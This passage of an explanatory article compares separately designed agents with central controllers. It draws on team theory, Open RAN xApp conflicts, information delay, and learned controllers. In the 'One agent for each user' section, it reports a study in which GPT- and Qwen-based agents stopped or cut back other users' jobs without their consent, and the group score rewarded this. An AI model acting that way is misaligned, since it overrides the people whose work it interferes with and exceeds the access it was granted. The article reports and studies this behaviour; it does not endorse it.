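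A small example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose subsystem 1 is about to push subsystem 2 from 0 to 1. Deadbeat control applies −1, which costs 1 and keeps the state at 0. If subsystem 2 affects nothing afterwards, applying −½ and accepting a state of ½ lowers the total cost to ¼ + ¼ = ½. But the designer of subsystem 2 can't know this is safe. If subsystem 2 has a strong effect on subsystem 1, the remaining ½ could cause a very large disturbance one step later.

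No method that uses only local models can guarantee a better ratio if subsystems can affect each other in a loop, for example from subsystem 1 to subsystem 2 and back. If a subsystem affects no others, its designer can leave part of a disturbance in place. This never performs worse than deadbeat control and sometimes performs better, but the worst-case ratio stays the same. In a system where every subsystem affects every other, improving the guarantee requires every designer to know every model. *Optimal Disturbance Accommodation with Limited Model Information* (2011) gives a similar bound, about 2.6 at $\epsilon = 1$, for controllers that must also cancel outside disturbances.

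These guarantees apply only to linear systems in which each subsystem has as many controls as states, and the subsystems affect each other's states but not each other's costs. The two servers don't qualify, because they interact through the payoff, and neither do maintenance agents with on/off repairs. Even for systems that qualify, the ratio describes the worst case, so a factor of 2 doesn't predict what an ordinary plant would lose. Farokhi and colleagues report that earlier methods, which designed each controller as if the others hardly mattered, worked well when the coupling was negligible but could not guarantee even stability when it was stronger.

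### Conventions that only one pair understands

Agents that train together can settle on conventions that an outsider has no way to guess. In the two-part machine with the visible inspector, agent 2 inferred from an inspection that part 1 had failed, and the expected cost was 0.30. The expected cost is also 0.30 under the opposite convention, where agent 1 orders an inspection when its part is fine and agent 2 treats the absence of an inspector as the warning.

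Each agent would have passed every test with its own partner, but pairing agent 1 from one team with agent 2 from the other gives an expected cost of 2.80, worse than the 2.50 for two agents that never do anything. Agent 2 repairs its part only when part 1 is working, so it leaves its part broken when both have failed.

Zero-shot coordination is the task of working well with a partner one has never practised with. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues studied it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Their standard agents scored about 24 points out of 25 with partners from the same training run, but only about 2.5 with partners that the same method had produced in a different run. The researchers then shuffled interchangeable features of the game, such as card colours, during training so that agents couldn't base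 conventions on them. Together with an extra training task, this raised the score with unfamiliar partners to about 22.

Shuffling helps because it leaves only the conventions that another developer could find independently. Sometimes the problem favours one convention. If parts failed 30 per cent of the time instead of half the time, ordering an inspection for a failed part would cost 0.03 on average, compared with 0.07 for the opposite convention. Two careful developers would then both choose the cheaper one. In the original machine the two conventions cost the same, so the developers would have to agree on one.

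### When one agent is retrained or replaced

Upgrading one component can make the whole system worse. Suppose the two servers start with agents that one designer built together, and firm 2 then installs a new agent that uses $a_2 = m_2$. The new agent may do better in every test on a server running alone, but the team's payoff falls from 1.10 to 0.90. If firm 1 retrains its agent to work with the new agent, the payoff rises to 1.04.

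It also matters whether the firms retrain at the same time. Suppose both agents start by ignoring each other and earn 0.38. If only firm 1 retrains, the payoff rises immediately to 1.04. If both firms retrain at the same time, each against the other's previous version, both overcorrect, and the payoff is 0.63 after one round, 0.79 after two and 0.90 after three. Staggered updates are therefore better here, although a firm that always waits for the other may have a poor partner for a while.

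### Phone networks with control software from several vendors

Open RAN is an approach to building the radio part of a mobile phone network from components that different companies can supply. Control applications adjust the base stations automatically. Those that make decisions every 10 milliseconds to one second are called xApps, and slower ones are called rApps. One application might balance the load between cells while another saves energy.

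*Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, a survey by Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026), cites an industry count of more than 50 independent vendors building such applications. Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZODIAC* that vendors usually design, train and test their applications in isolation, so nobody knows how the applications will behave together until they run together. Some researchers have proposed training them jointly, but Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, doubt that competing vendors would cooperate enough to do this.

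The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the specifications, distinguishes three kinds of conflict. Sharma and colleagues give examples of each.

- In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter. Both might change how much radio capacity a slice receives, where a slice is a part of the network reserved for one kind of service.
- In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same result. One might change the capacity of a slice and the other the transmission power, and both affect download speeds.
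- In an implicit conflict, one application affects another's work through a side effect. For example, one might change a cell's bandwidth, which also changes how much capacity another has to divide among the slices.

Indirect conflicts are the closest to team theory because they involve strong interaction between separate decisions. In an implicit conflict, the designers may not know the interaction exists, so they can't include it in a model. Direct conflicts fall outside the standard theory, which assumes each agent controls its own variables. When two applications set the same parameter, the latest command usually takes effect.

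In a testbed example from *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), an application that maximises download speed achieved a median of about 4 megabits per second when it ran alone. When an energy-saving application ran at the same time, the two kept reversing each other's settings. The speed fell by about half, and the network used more radio capacity than under the energy-saving application alone. In other experiments, users lost 16 per cent of their download speed even when the applications had similar goals, and conflicting goals reduced performance by up to 30 per cent.

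An operator that wants both speed and energy savings would give up some speed anyway, so not all of the 50 per cent is a loss from separate control. To measure that loss, one would have to compare the pair with a single controller that weighs both goals. Brach del Prever and colleagues consider a single controller for an entire network impractical, because it would have to choose among too many combinations of settings in real time.

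They ran their main experiments on Colosseum, a testbed that sends signals through cables and emulates the radio channel. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) used real radio transmission to three phones. One application gave extra capacity to a priority slice, and the other divided capacity equally. With two of the three phones on the priority slice, the applications disagreed only about whether that slice should get 58 or 50 per cent of capacity. Both sent new settings every 10 seconds.

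This small disagreement made download speeds unstable. In one run, a phone's speed swung by more than a factor of two. When the controller always rejected the second application's commands, the typical variation within a run fell from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. The average speed rose from 14.16 to 15.05, but that gain could easily be chance, because there were ten runs of each kind and results varied widely between runs. The clear benefit was stability, which the researchers achieved by giving one application priority, without finding a better compromise between the two.

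In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) counted conflicts on a testbed with five phones. Their detector logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts in 17 minutes. These counts are weak evidence of how common conflicts would be in practice, because the researchers set one application to guarantee 40 per cent of the capacity to a phone in each of three slices and the other to cap every slice at 39 per cent. They also didn't measure how much the conflicts reduced performance.

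The result of a direct conflict can depend on which application sends commands more often. In *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026) tested each application alone on Colosseum and then predicted how a pair would behave. If one sends a command every 2 seconds and the other every 10, their method gives the faster one five sixths of the weight. The predicted distributions of download speeds were close to the measured ones. This suggests that a vendor could make its application prevail by having it send commands more often, whether or not its goal matters more to the operator. The method assumes that neither application changes its decisions much in response to the other, so it may fail when they do.

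Predicting when conflicts will be severe is harder. Fang and colleagues use records of applications running separately to search for the network conditions under which they would conflict. In simulation, their severity ranking correlated with the true ranking at about 0.48, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods they tested. The method is useful for choosing which conditions to test, but it can't replace running the applications together.

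Some conflicts are not worth fixing. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated four applications and found an average of 118 conflicts per run. Their system intervened in 23 of them. Its interventions were worth more on average than those of a policy that always intervened, but their total value was lower by the same scoring. The best simple rule was to intervene in the 53 cases where the expected net benefit was positive.

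All these results come from simulators or testbeds, not live commercial networks. In the three-phone and five-phone experiments, the applications followed fixed formulas, so separate design can cause problems even when no agent learns.

### One agent for each user

The applications in a phone network serve the same operator, but personal AI agents may serve people who want different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. They tested five language models in 77 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, the users shared a budget of AI tokens, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

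The table shows results for two of the models. For the token budget and the merge queue, the score is the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. For the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

| What the users share | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
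| Token budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Token budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Merge queue | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did. Messages helped a lot with the token budget, where teams that couldn't communicate scored only 7 and 2 per cent. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, perhaps because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

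The agents often did badly even when they did not fight over resources. In the token-budget scenarios, many did nothing. With four users, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5's agents acted at some point, but with sixteen users, 10 per cent did. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole drop.

Teams also lacked a shared idea of what mattered most. In the merge queue, a single agent almost always merged the more valuable of two changes first, while teams did so for only 19 to 49 per cent of pairs. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents the release manager's priorities and added a lead agent that dropped the least important change at the start. The teams' score rose to 97 per cent, above that of the single agent. Opus 5 did about as well with the priorities alone. In team theory's terms, the priorities gave the agents a common payoff, and the agents acted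 on it.

Agents based on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total score than other runs of the same scenario, so the group score can reward behaviour that individual users would object to.

In the clinic, when patients gave their details over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent knew every relevant fact in 80 per cent of the cases where a patient missed the deadline. The agents often booked a later day rather than move a routine appointment. With clearer instructions on when to move appointments and when to act on information from relatives, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent. The single agent's 84 per cent came from runs without these instructions, so it can't be fairly compared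 with the teams' 95 per cent.

In the group orders, special requests often reached the ordering agent too late. Another agent had sent the request to the ordering agent in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, but the request was in its context by the time the agent ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent. The researchers reran failed orders and blocked each purchase until the agent had read its messages. For Opus 5, 73 per cent of reruns honoured the request with the block, compared with 46 per cent without it. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made little difference.

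### Where team theory gives way to game theory

A team can have several good sets of policies, but its members agree on how to rank them only if they share the same goals and beliefs about the world. *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models* (Başar, 1985) shows that agents with the same payoff who assign different probabilities to events are playing a game, because each expects a different result from the same policies. It can then matter who commits to a policy first, whereas the order does not change the optimum in a team with common beliefs.

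When the two servers' agents have common beliefs, they reach the team optimum by taking turns choosing their best reply to each other. Başar shows that when their beliefs differ, this process needs a further condition to settle. Suppose each agent believes that the other server's load varies three times as much as its own, with a correlation of 0.9. Each reply then overshoots by 2.43 times as much as the one before, so the agents never settle.

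However, a team can do worse when both agents share a mistaken belief than when only one holds it. If both agents wrongly believe that the loads are independent, both choose $a_i = m_i$ and earn 0.38. If only agent 2 makes this mistake and agent 1 knows agent 2's rule, they earn 1.04.

Different payoffs change the problem in another way. Suppose each firm is paid for the work its own server does and bears half of the interaction cost, so that firm $i$ earns

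$$2m_ia_i - a_i^2 - q\,a_1a_2.$$

The two firms' earnings still add up to the team's payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing only its own rule, each agent multiplies its load by $1/(1+qr/2)$, or 0.71. Together they earn 1.01, slightly less than the team's 1.10. Rivals who understand each other's behaviour therefore do much better here than teammates who ignore each other and earn 0.38.

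Rivals gain less than a team from sharing information. If both agents can see both loads, the two competing firms together earn 1.23 in equilibrium, while a team would earn 2.00. Sharing the readings adds 0.22 to the rivals' total and 0.90 to the team's. An engineer who used the team formula to decide whether to install a data link between competing firms would expect about four times the real benefit.

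Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each user's wishes. In the token-budget scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues assigned the values themselves. Opus 5 spread the results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models, which some users might prefer to a higher total. Designers can use team theory to find the best policies once someone has chosen the weights, but not to choose the weights themselves. If the users disagree about the weights or can gain by exaggerating their needs, the problem becomes one of bargaining and incentives.

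The same behaviour can also have different causes. Suppose the owner of the building, instead of the firms, pays for any strain on the power supply. Each firm's best rule is then $a_i = m_i$, and the payoff is 0.38 again. An engineer who looked only at the servers' speeds couldn't tell these selfish agents from agents whose designers didn't know about each other. Giving each firm the other's specifications would help if the designers didn't know about each other, but if the agents were selfish, the owner would have to start charging the firms for the strain.

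## When a real central controller does worse

Nobody can build the ideal controller that sets the centralised optimum. A real one has to wait for the readings, needs time to work out what to do, and may have learned its policy badly. If $J_R$ is what it achieves and $J_A$ is what the separate agents achieve, then

$$J_R - J_A = (J_C - J_A) - (J_C - J_R).$$

The first bracket is the separate agents' shortfall, which can't be smaller than the information loss. The second is the central controller's shortfall, and team theory doesn't cover how large that is. Centralising a system improves it only if the central controller's shortfall is smaller than the separate agents' shortfall.

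The floor argument assumed that a single controller can imitate any team. A controller with old readings can't do this, because it doesn't have the agents' current observations.

### Old readings from everywhere or a new one from here

In the earlier two-server example, with independent loads and an interaction of $q = 0.5$, the centralised optimum is 2.67, and separate agents that see only their own loads achieve 2.00. Suppose a real central controller receives both loads 3 seconds late, and the correlation between a load now and the same load $\tau$ seconds ago is $e^{-\tau/T}$, where the coherence time $T$ is 10 seconds.

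After 3 seconds the correlation is $a = 0.74$, so the controller's best forecast of each load is 0.74 times the old reading. The forecasts have $a^2 = 0.55$ times the variance of the loads, and the controller can't react to the variation it can't forecast. It therefore earns $0.55 \times 2.67 = 1.46$, less than the separate agents. If it treats the old readings as current, it earns 1.28. Once readings are more than 6.9 seconds old, treating them as current is worse than leaving both speeds at normal.

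*A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* traces the $a^2$ rule to Marschak and Radner's book, which also asked how much information a team should gather if gathering more takes longer. The paper proves a version that doesn't need Gaussian uncertainty and derives the break-even delay. If separate agents with current readings lose a share $L$ of the centralised optimum, they beat the delayed controller when

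$$\tau > \frac{T}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1-L}.$$

The table applies this to the two servers, with a coherence time of 10 seconds.

| Interaction $q$ | Correlation $r$ between the loads | Share lost by separate agents | Separate agents win if the controller's readings are older than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1% | 0.05 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 1.4 seconds |
| 0.9 | 0 | 81% | 8.3 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 6% | 0.3 seconds |
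| 0.9 | 0.9 | 45% | 3.0 seconds |

When the interaction is weak, even a very short delay makes the central controller do worse than separate agents, but when it is strong, the controller can do better even with data almost a full coherence time old. For a hundred servers on one supply with $q = 0.5$, the longest tolerable delay would be 3.4 seconds instead of 1.4, although collecting a hundred readings would probably take longer too.

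The formula assumes that information about every load becomes outdated at the same rate and that the agents' actions don't affect later loads. Different rates can change the answer a lot. In the paper's example, the total workload of two servers changes slowly while the difference between them changes quickly. An old report is still useful for setting total capacity, but nearly useless for deciding which server should get the next job.

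There is also a better option than either of these two. Let each agent keep its own current reading and also receive the 3-second-old readings from both servers. The agents can use the old readings to coordinate, as the central controller did, and react separately to whatever has changed in their own load since then. The team earns

$$a^2 J_C + (1-a^2) J_D = 2.37,$$

which is more than the 1.46 of the delayed controller and the 2.00 of agents without reports. This arrangement can never do worse than a central controller with reports of the same age, since each agent could always ignore its current reading and apply the controller's rule. So if delay is the only problem, the reports should go to the agents. The paper leaves such mixtures out of its main comparison, which covers only agents whose readings all have the same age.

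### How far an agent should look

In a large network, an agent can also wait for readings from part of the system. For conditions along a line, the loss depends, as before, on $\ell_c$, the distance over which conditions matter to the agent's decision, and $\ell_s$, the distance over which they resemble each other. If readings travel at speed $v$ and the agent must use readings of a single age, the best viewing distance is

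$$x^* = \frac{\ell_c}{2}\ln\frac{\ell_c + vT}{\ell_c + 2\ell_s},$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

For example, let $\ell_c$ and $\ell_s$ both be 1 kilometre, and let readings travel 5 kilometres in one coherence time. An agent that uses only its own current reading gets 67 per cent of the value of perfect information. Looking about 350 metres each way raises that to 73 per cent, but looking a kilometre gives 64 per cent, which is worse than using only its own reading. If readings travelled less than 2 kilometres in a coherence time, the agent would do best to use only its own reading.

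The best viewing distance depends on the decision as well as the network. In the paper's simulated ring of 64 nodes, it rose from one step to five when the distance over which conditions mattered to each decision increased from 0.7 to 6 steps and nothing else changed.

Similar results hold when actions do affect later conditions. Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato (2021), in *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?*, studied agents that try to reach the same state despite random disturbances. If delays grow fast enough with the number of links, agents that use only their nearest neighbours' measurements can outperform a controller in which every agent uses every other agent's measurements. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) shows that agents should use all the measurements if the delay is instead the same however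 many they use.

Network delay can cause a permanent loss even when agents pass on everything they know. In *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making*, Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues (2026) consider agents that receive new observations at every step and try to identify which of several hypotheses is true. Each agent always lacks the newest observations from distant parts of the network. As data accumulate, its error rate falls towards zero at the same exponential rate as that of a central classifier with no delay. But the ratio of the agent's error rate to the central classifier's never falls to one, and in some networks it stays in the hundreds or more.

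This is the kind of floor team theory predicts, measured against a classifier that receives all observations at once. A real classifier at one node of the same network would have to wait for those observations, so it could do no better than the best agent at that node.

### The time it takes to decide

Even if all the readings arrive instantly, they become outdated while the central controller calculates. *Safe and Energy-Aware Decentralized PDE-Constrained Optimization-Based Control of Multi-UAVs* (2026) simulates drones that drop water on a wildfire. A typical drone needs a new command about every 0.1 seconds. With ten drones, the central controller took 0.26 seconds to calculate each step, while the separate controllers were fast enough.

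The separate controllers also suppressed the fire better, but they used more water and battery charge, so this is weaker evidence for separate control than it seems. They used more because each drone acted on its own local objective without relying on its neighbours. The central controller held drones back until moving them was worthwhile for the whole team. Which result is better depends on how much the operator values saving water and battery charge compared with a smaller fire.

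Economists have found the same effect in organisations. Van Zandt's *Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* shows that dividing up decisions can help because calculation takes time, even when communication costs nothing. Radner worked on this problem with Van Zandt decades after his theorem. Their paper *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (1999) finds that larger organisations gain by sharing information and costs, but that processing delays crowd out recent information.

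### More reports than one model can read

For language models, the limit is often how much text fits in the context window. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) proves that a central rule that sees all the agents' messages can't do worse than a rule that sees only a summary of them. The proof is the imitation argument again, since the central rule could produce the same summary itself.

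The reader can do this only if the messages fit in its context window, which means that $N$ messages of $m$ tokens each need $Nm \le W$, where $W$ is the window size in tokens. A window of 128,000 tokens holds 64 reports of 2,000 tokens. If there are 200 reports, the designer can drop about two thirds of them, shorten each to 640 tokens, or have other agents summarise them in groups. A larger computing budget doesn't help, because the window stays the same size.

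Summarising in groups gets around the limit, but mistakes can build up from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues analyse this with agents that vote on a yes-or-no question. Groups of three take a majority vote, groups of three such results vote again, and so on. Suppose each agent is right 60 per cent of the time, and the votes in a group have a correlation of 0.6 because the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If one message in ten arrives wrong, their formula gives 58 per cent accuracy for 81 agents in four layers, less than a single agent's 60 per cent. If one message in twenty arrives wrong, accuracy rises to 63 per cent.

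That is a small gain for 81 agents. In the second case, each new layer triples the number of agents but increases the team's advantage over guessing by at most 8 per cent. If giving a single agent three times as many tokens increases its advantage by more than that, the single agent is the better use of the budget. Liu and colleagues generalise this comparison into a condition for when a team beats one agent on an equal budget. They tested the condition on simulated voters, not language models, but they cite equal-budget experiments on language models by Kim and colleagues in 2025, in which the value of a team depended strongly on the task and on how the agents were organised.

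When all the material fits in one model, the proposition's premise holds, and in TeamGym a single model with all the facts beat the teams. But TeamGym's documents were already short extracts, so the test doesn't show what happens when the material is too long for one model.

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the best balance between central and divided control. They kept the same language model and the same five agents, and varied how much of the work a coordinator handed to a decentralised group. At the centralised extreme, a controller planned the work, assigned it and reviewed the results, so even there no single agent did everything. In five of six settings, some intermediate arrangement had a higher average accuracy than both extremes.

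That count is not evidence that intermediate arrangements are better. The researchers ran each of 15 arrangements two or three times, and 13 of the 15 were intermediate. If all 15 were equally good and equally noisy, an intermediate one would do best 13 times in 15, or in about five settings out of six. Peng and colleagues do report that some tasks had clearly better arrangements, but no single arrangement was best across tasks.

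### When the central controller learns badly

A learned central controller chooses among many more combinations of actions than each separate agent does, so it may do worse even with information about the whole system. This happened in the maintenance experiment when three or four parts had to work.

In *Learning to crawl*, Gagliardi and Seminara (2025) measured how this problem grows with size. Their simulated robot is a row of suckers joined by springs, loosely inspired by an octopus arm. A wave of contraction runs along the springs, and the robot moves forward if the suckers grip the ground at the right moments. Each sucker senses only whether the springs next to it are compressed or stretched. The reward is the whole robot's speed.

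The controllers used Q-learning with a table that holds one value for every combination of spring states and actions. With 12 suckers, a separate agent for an inner sucker needs 8 entries, while one controller for the whole robot needs about 8.4 million.

| Who controls the 12 suckers | Entries per table | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One central controller | 8.4 million | Fastest |
| Two controllers with six suckers each | 2,048 | Almost as fast |
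| One agent per sucker, each with its own policy | 8 or fewer | Central controller is about 17% faster |
| One agent per sucker, all with the same policy | 16 | Central controller is about 30% faster |

The central controller performed better at this size and was less affected by faults. When one random sucker malfunctioned at each step, central control slowed by less than 10 per cent and separate control by about 20 per cent. When the sucker at the head failed permanently, fully separate control slowed by 60 per cent and two controllers by less than 20 per cent.

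With 15 suckers, the central controller's table has over 500 million entries, and the controller was slightly slower than three controllers with five suckers each. It could have represented their policies exactly, so it must have been slower because of learning loss. Beyond 15 suckers, its training failed. Dividing the control wasn't enough by itself, because agents with separate policies also failed to learn beyond 15 suckers. Agents that shared one policy still learned with more than 30, and dividing the robot among several controllers also worked for larger robots.

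The tables exaggerate how hard central control is to learn, since a neural network can treat similar situations alike. But even with neural networks, separate controllers can learn faster than a central one. In *MUSIC*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained two simulated, muscle-driven hands to play the piano, and compared one policy for both hands with a separate policy for each. Every policy received the positions of both hands and the upcoming notes, so the separate policies had no information loss.

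The central policy typically needed around 30 per cent more training iterations to reach the same performance as the separate policies. Training for one piece took roughly a week on one graphics processor, so the central policy could need about two extra days. Xu and colleagues also write that the separate policies ended up better, which is hard to reconcile with the central policy reaching the same level later. It is safer to conclude that the separate policies learned faster.

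The result also depended on dividing the work beforehand. The researchers assigned the bass clef notes to the left hand and the treble clef notes to the right, and rewarded each hand for its own notes. Without this assignment, a hand could increase its reward by staying away from all the keys, and the central policy did better. The hands no longer had a common goal, so this failure is a design mismatch. A good division of the work can make learning easier, but someone has to know it in advance.

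### What the theory can still predict

None of these results violates the lower bound, but the theory doesn't determine whether separate agents will do better or worse than the central controller an engineer could actually install.

When the problem is delay, an engineer can predict whether a central controller will beat the separate agents from the information loss, the age of the readings and the coherence time. If the information loss is 25 per cent, the central controller has to keep at least 75 per cent of the optimum to win. The server controller would keep 82 per cent with readings 1 second old, but 55 per cent with readings 3 seconds old. A learned controller has the same 75 per cent target, but no comparable formula predicts how much training will achieve. The engineer has to train the controller and measure it at the size of the real system, since the crawling robot's central controller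 won with 12 suckers and lost with 15.
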